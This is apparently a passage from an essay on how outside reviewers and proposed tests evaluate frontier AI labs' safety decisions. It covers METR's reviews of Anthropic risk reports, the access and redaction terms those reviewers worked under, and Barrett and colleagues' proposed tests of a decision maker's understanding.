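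Observing a bias at a lab wouldn't be very hard. A company could tell a random half of its safety staff that a safeguard blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and tell the other half that it lets 5% through. If the two halves made different recommendations, the wording would be affecting the staff's judgements.

Until someone does this, Roy-Stang and Davies's work is most useful as prescriptive advice. They recommend that teams write down several possible risks before choosing which to work on, and that report writers shuffle the order of the options for each board member. These steps take little effort, so a lab might sensibly adopt them without knowing whether its staff have the bias, though it would also need evidence that the steps help.

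### Separate marks for the argument and the conclusion

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies a standard of evidence to each major claim in a risk report. It assesses adequacy of information, meaning whether the company has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. It also assesses analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company's confidence matches the evidence. Finally, it states whether the reviewers agree with the claim.

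An outside reviewer can judge a report's evidence, reasoning and conclusions differently. METR found that the evidence in a pilot report Anthropic published in 2025 was clear and reasonably complete, and that the reasoning was mostly clear. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and again found the evidence generally clear, but objected to the strength of the reasoning in multiple places. On automated research, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument.

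A reviewer can consistently find a company's argument that a risk is very low too weak and still agree with the conclusion. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the risk is very low, which is odds of 4 to 1, and needs to be 95% confident before she agrees. The company's survey result is 1.5 times as likely if the risk is very low as if it isn't. This raises her odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%, so the company's argument isn't good enough. The results of her own tests and several months of uneventful use are together ten times as likely if the risk is very low. Her odds are now 60 to 1, or about 98%, and she agrees. A single grade for the report couldn't show both that its argument was too weak and that she agreed with its conclusion.

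METR's reviews mainly assess whether a written argument is sound, and they make few claims about how Anthropic reached its decisions. A risk report may leave out the reasons that persuaded the chief executive, or include some that nobody thought of until after the decision, so a flaw in its argument isn't necessarily a flaw in anyone's thinking. METR came closer to examining how Anthropic reached its decisions when it looked at how the company had followed up its staff's survey answers, because that follow-up was part of Anthropic's own assessment.

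### What reviewers can see and print

A company controls what an outside reviewer sees and what she can publish. For the sabotage review, METR read an unredacted version of the report along with other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have cut any part of their review or blocked its publication, but it did neither. They made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

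A company's veto over outside reviews can distort the public record. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed, and may not learn of any that it blocked. A reviewer who wants to publish also has a reason to soften any criticism.

The terms were different for the autumn study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a list of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who is sure that METR is honest may still wonder whether she would have reached the same conclusion.

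Redactions mattered much less in other reviews. In its review of the August report on automated research, METR described every important redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

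Anthropic has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the autumn study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

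Access like this could let reviewers watch a release decision as it happens, which no scorecard can do, though METR's autumn study had another purpose. More companies will soon have outsiders examining their work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors will learn how labs decide only if someone asks them to find out.

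### Testing the decision maker

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose examining the person who decides. They argue that a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but that this is no longer a safe inference because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that look coherent without anyone having understood them.

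Under their method, the decision maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that she understands enough to make a particular decision. She has to show that she understands four things: the safety argument, the system and the setting where people will use it, the decision, and why she faces this decision instead of some alternative. For each of the four, she should be able to reason about it, explain it, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising, which makes 20 things to check.

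Nobody could understand every detail of a frontier model's safety case, so the method lets the decision-maker rely on experts if she says where she does so and why she trusts them. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works may be harmless if only the result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption she can't assess, she has to resolve the problem, find someone she has good reason to trust, or not decide. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing her understanding, for example by having her defend the safety case without help from AI or find the error in a plausible but faulty AI-generated argument.

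They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on a book's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They were able to devise tests for all four subjects and all five abilities, but nobody has taken the tests yet, so it isn't known whether they are practical or whether they distinguish people who understand from people who have rehearsed.

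Passing these tests wouldn't prove that someone decides well. A chief executive might explain the risks perfectly and still ship because she can't bear to lose the lead. Another might choose well despite explaining the risks badly, like Friedman's billiard player. The tests would still help critics meet Hullman's criteria, under which they can't call a choice biased without knowing what information the chooser had and how she understood the problem.

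The questions about prediction and revision could be even more valuable. Before a rival releases anything, an assessor could ask the chief executive what evidence would make her delay a release and what she would do if a rival shipped first, and record her answers. If she then shipped even though her own conditions for delay had been met, the assessor would have evidence of inconsistency that didn't depend on choosing a reference point or a utility function afterwards.

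The table gives the answers for these evaluations, and for the race models and arguments from conduct discussed earlier.

| Evaluation | What standard does it use? | Does it claim to say how a lab decides? | What observation supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race models | Each developer's best way of pursuing its own payoff | Only when someone uses the model as a forecast | None built into the model; the forecaster has to supply it |
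| Arguments from conduct to belief | Rough consistency between beliefs, aims and actions | Yes | Public choices and statements, which usually fit several different beliefs |
| Future of Life Institute's grades | Responsible practice, as a panel of experts sees it | Occasionally, in its general findings | Public records, news reports and companies' own answers |
| SaferAI's ratings (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power | No | None needed, since the scores are for documents |
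| Checks on kept promises | The company's own commitments | It covers what the company did, but not why | Whether a promised document appeared |
| Lists of biases, such as Roy-Stang and Davies's | Accurate judgement and rational choice | As a possibility to test | Experiments on people outside the labs |
| METR's reviews | Whether evidence and reasoning support a stated conclusion | Rarely | Risk reports and, for some reviews, internal data and interviews |
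| Barrett and colleagues' tests | Enough understanding for the decision at hand | They would show what the decision maker understands | None yet from a real lab |
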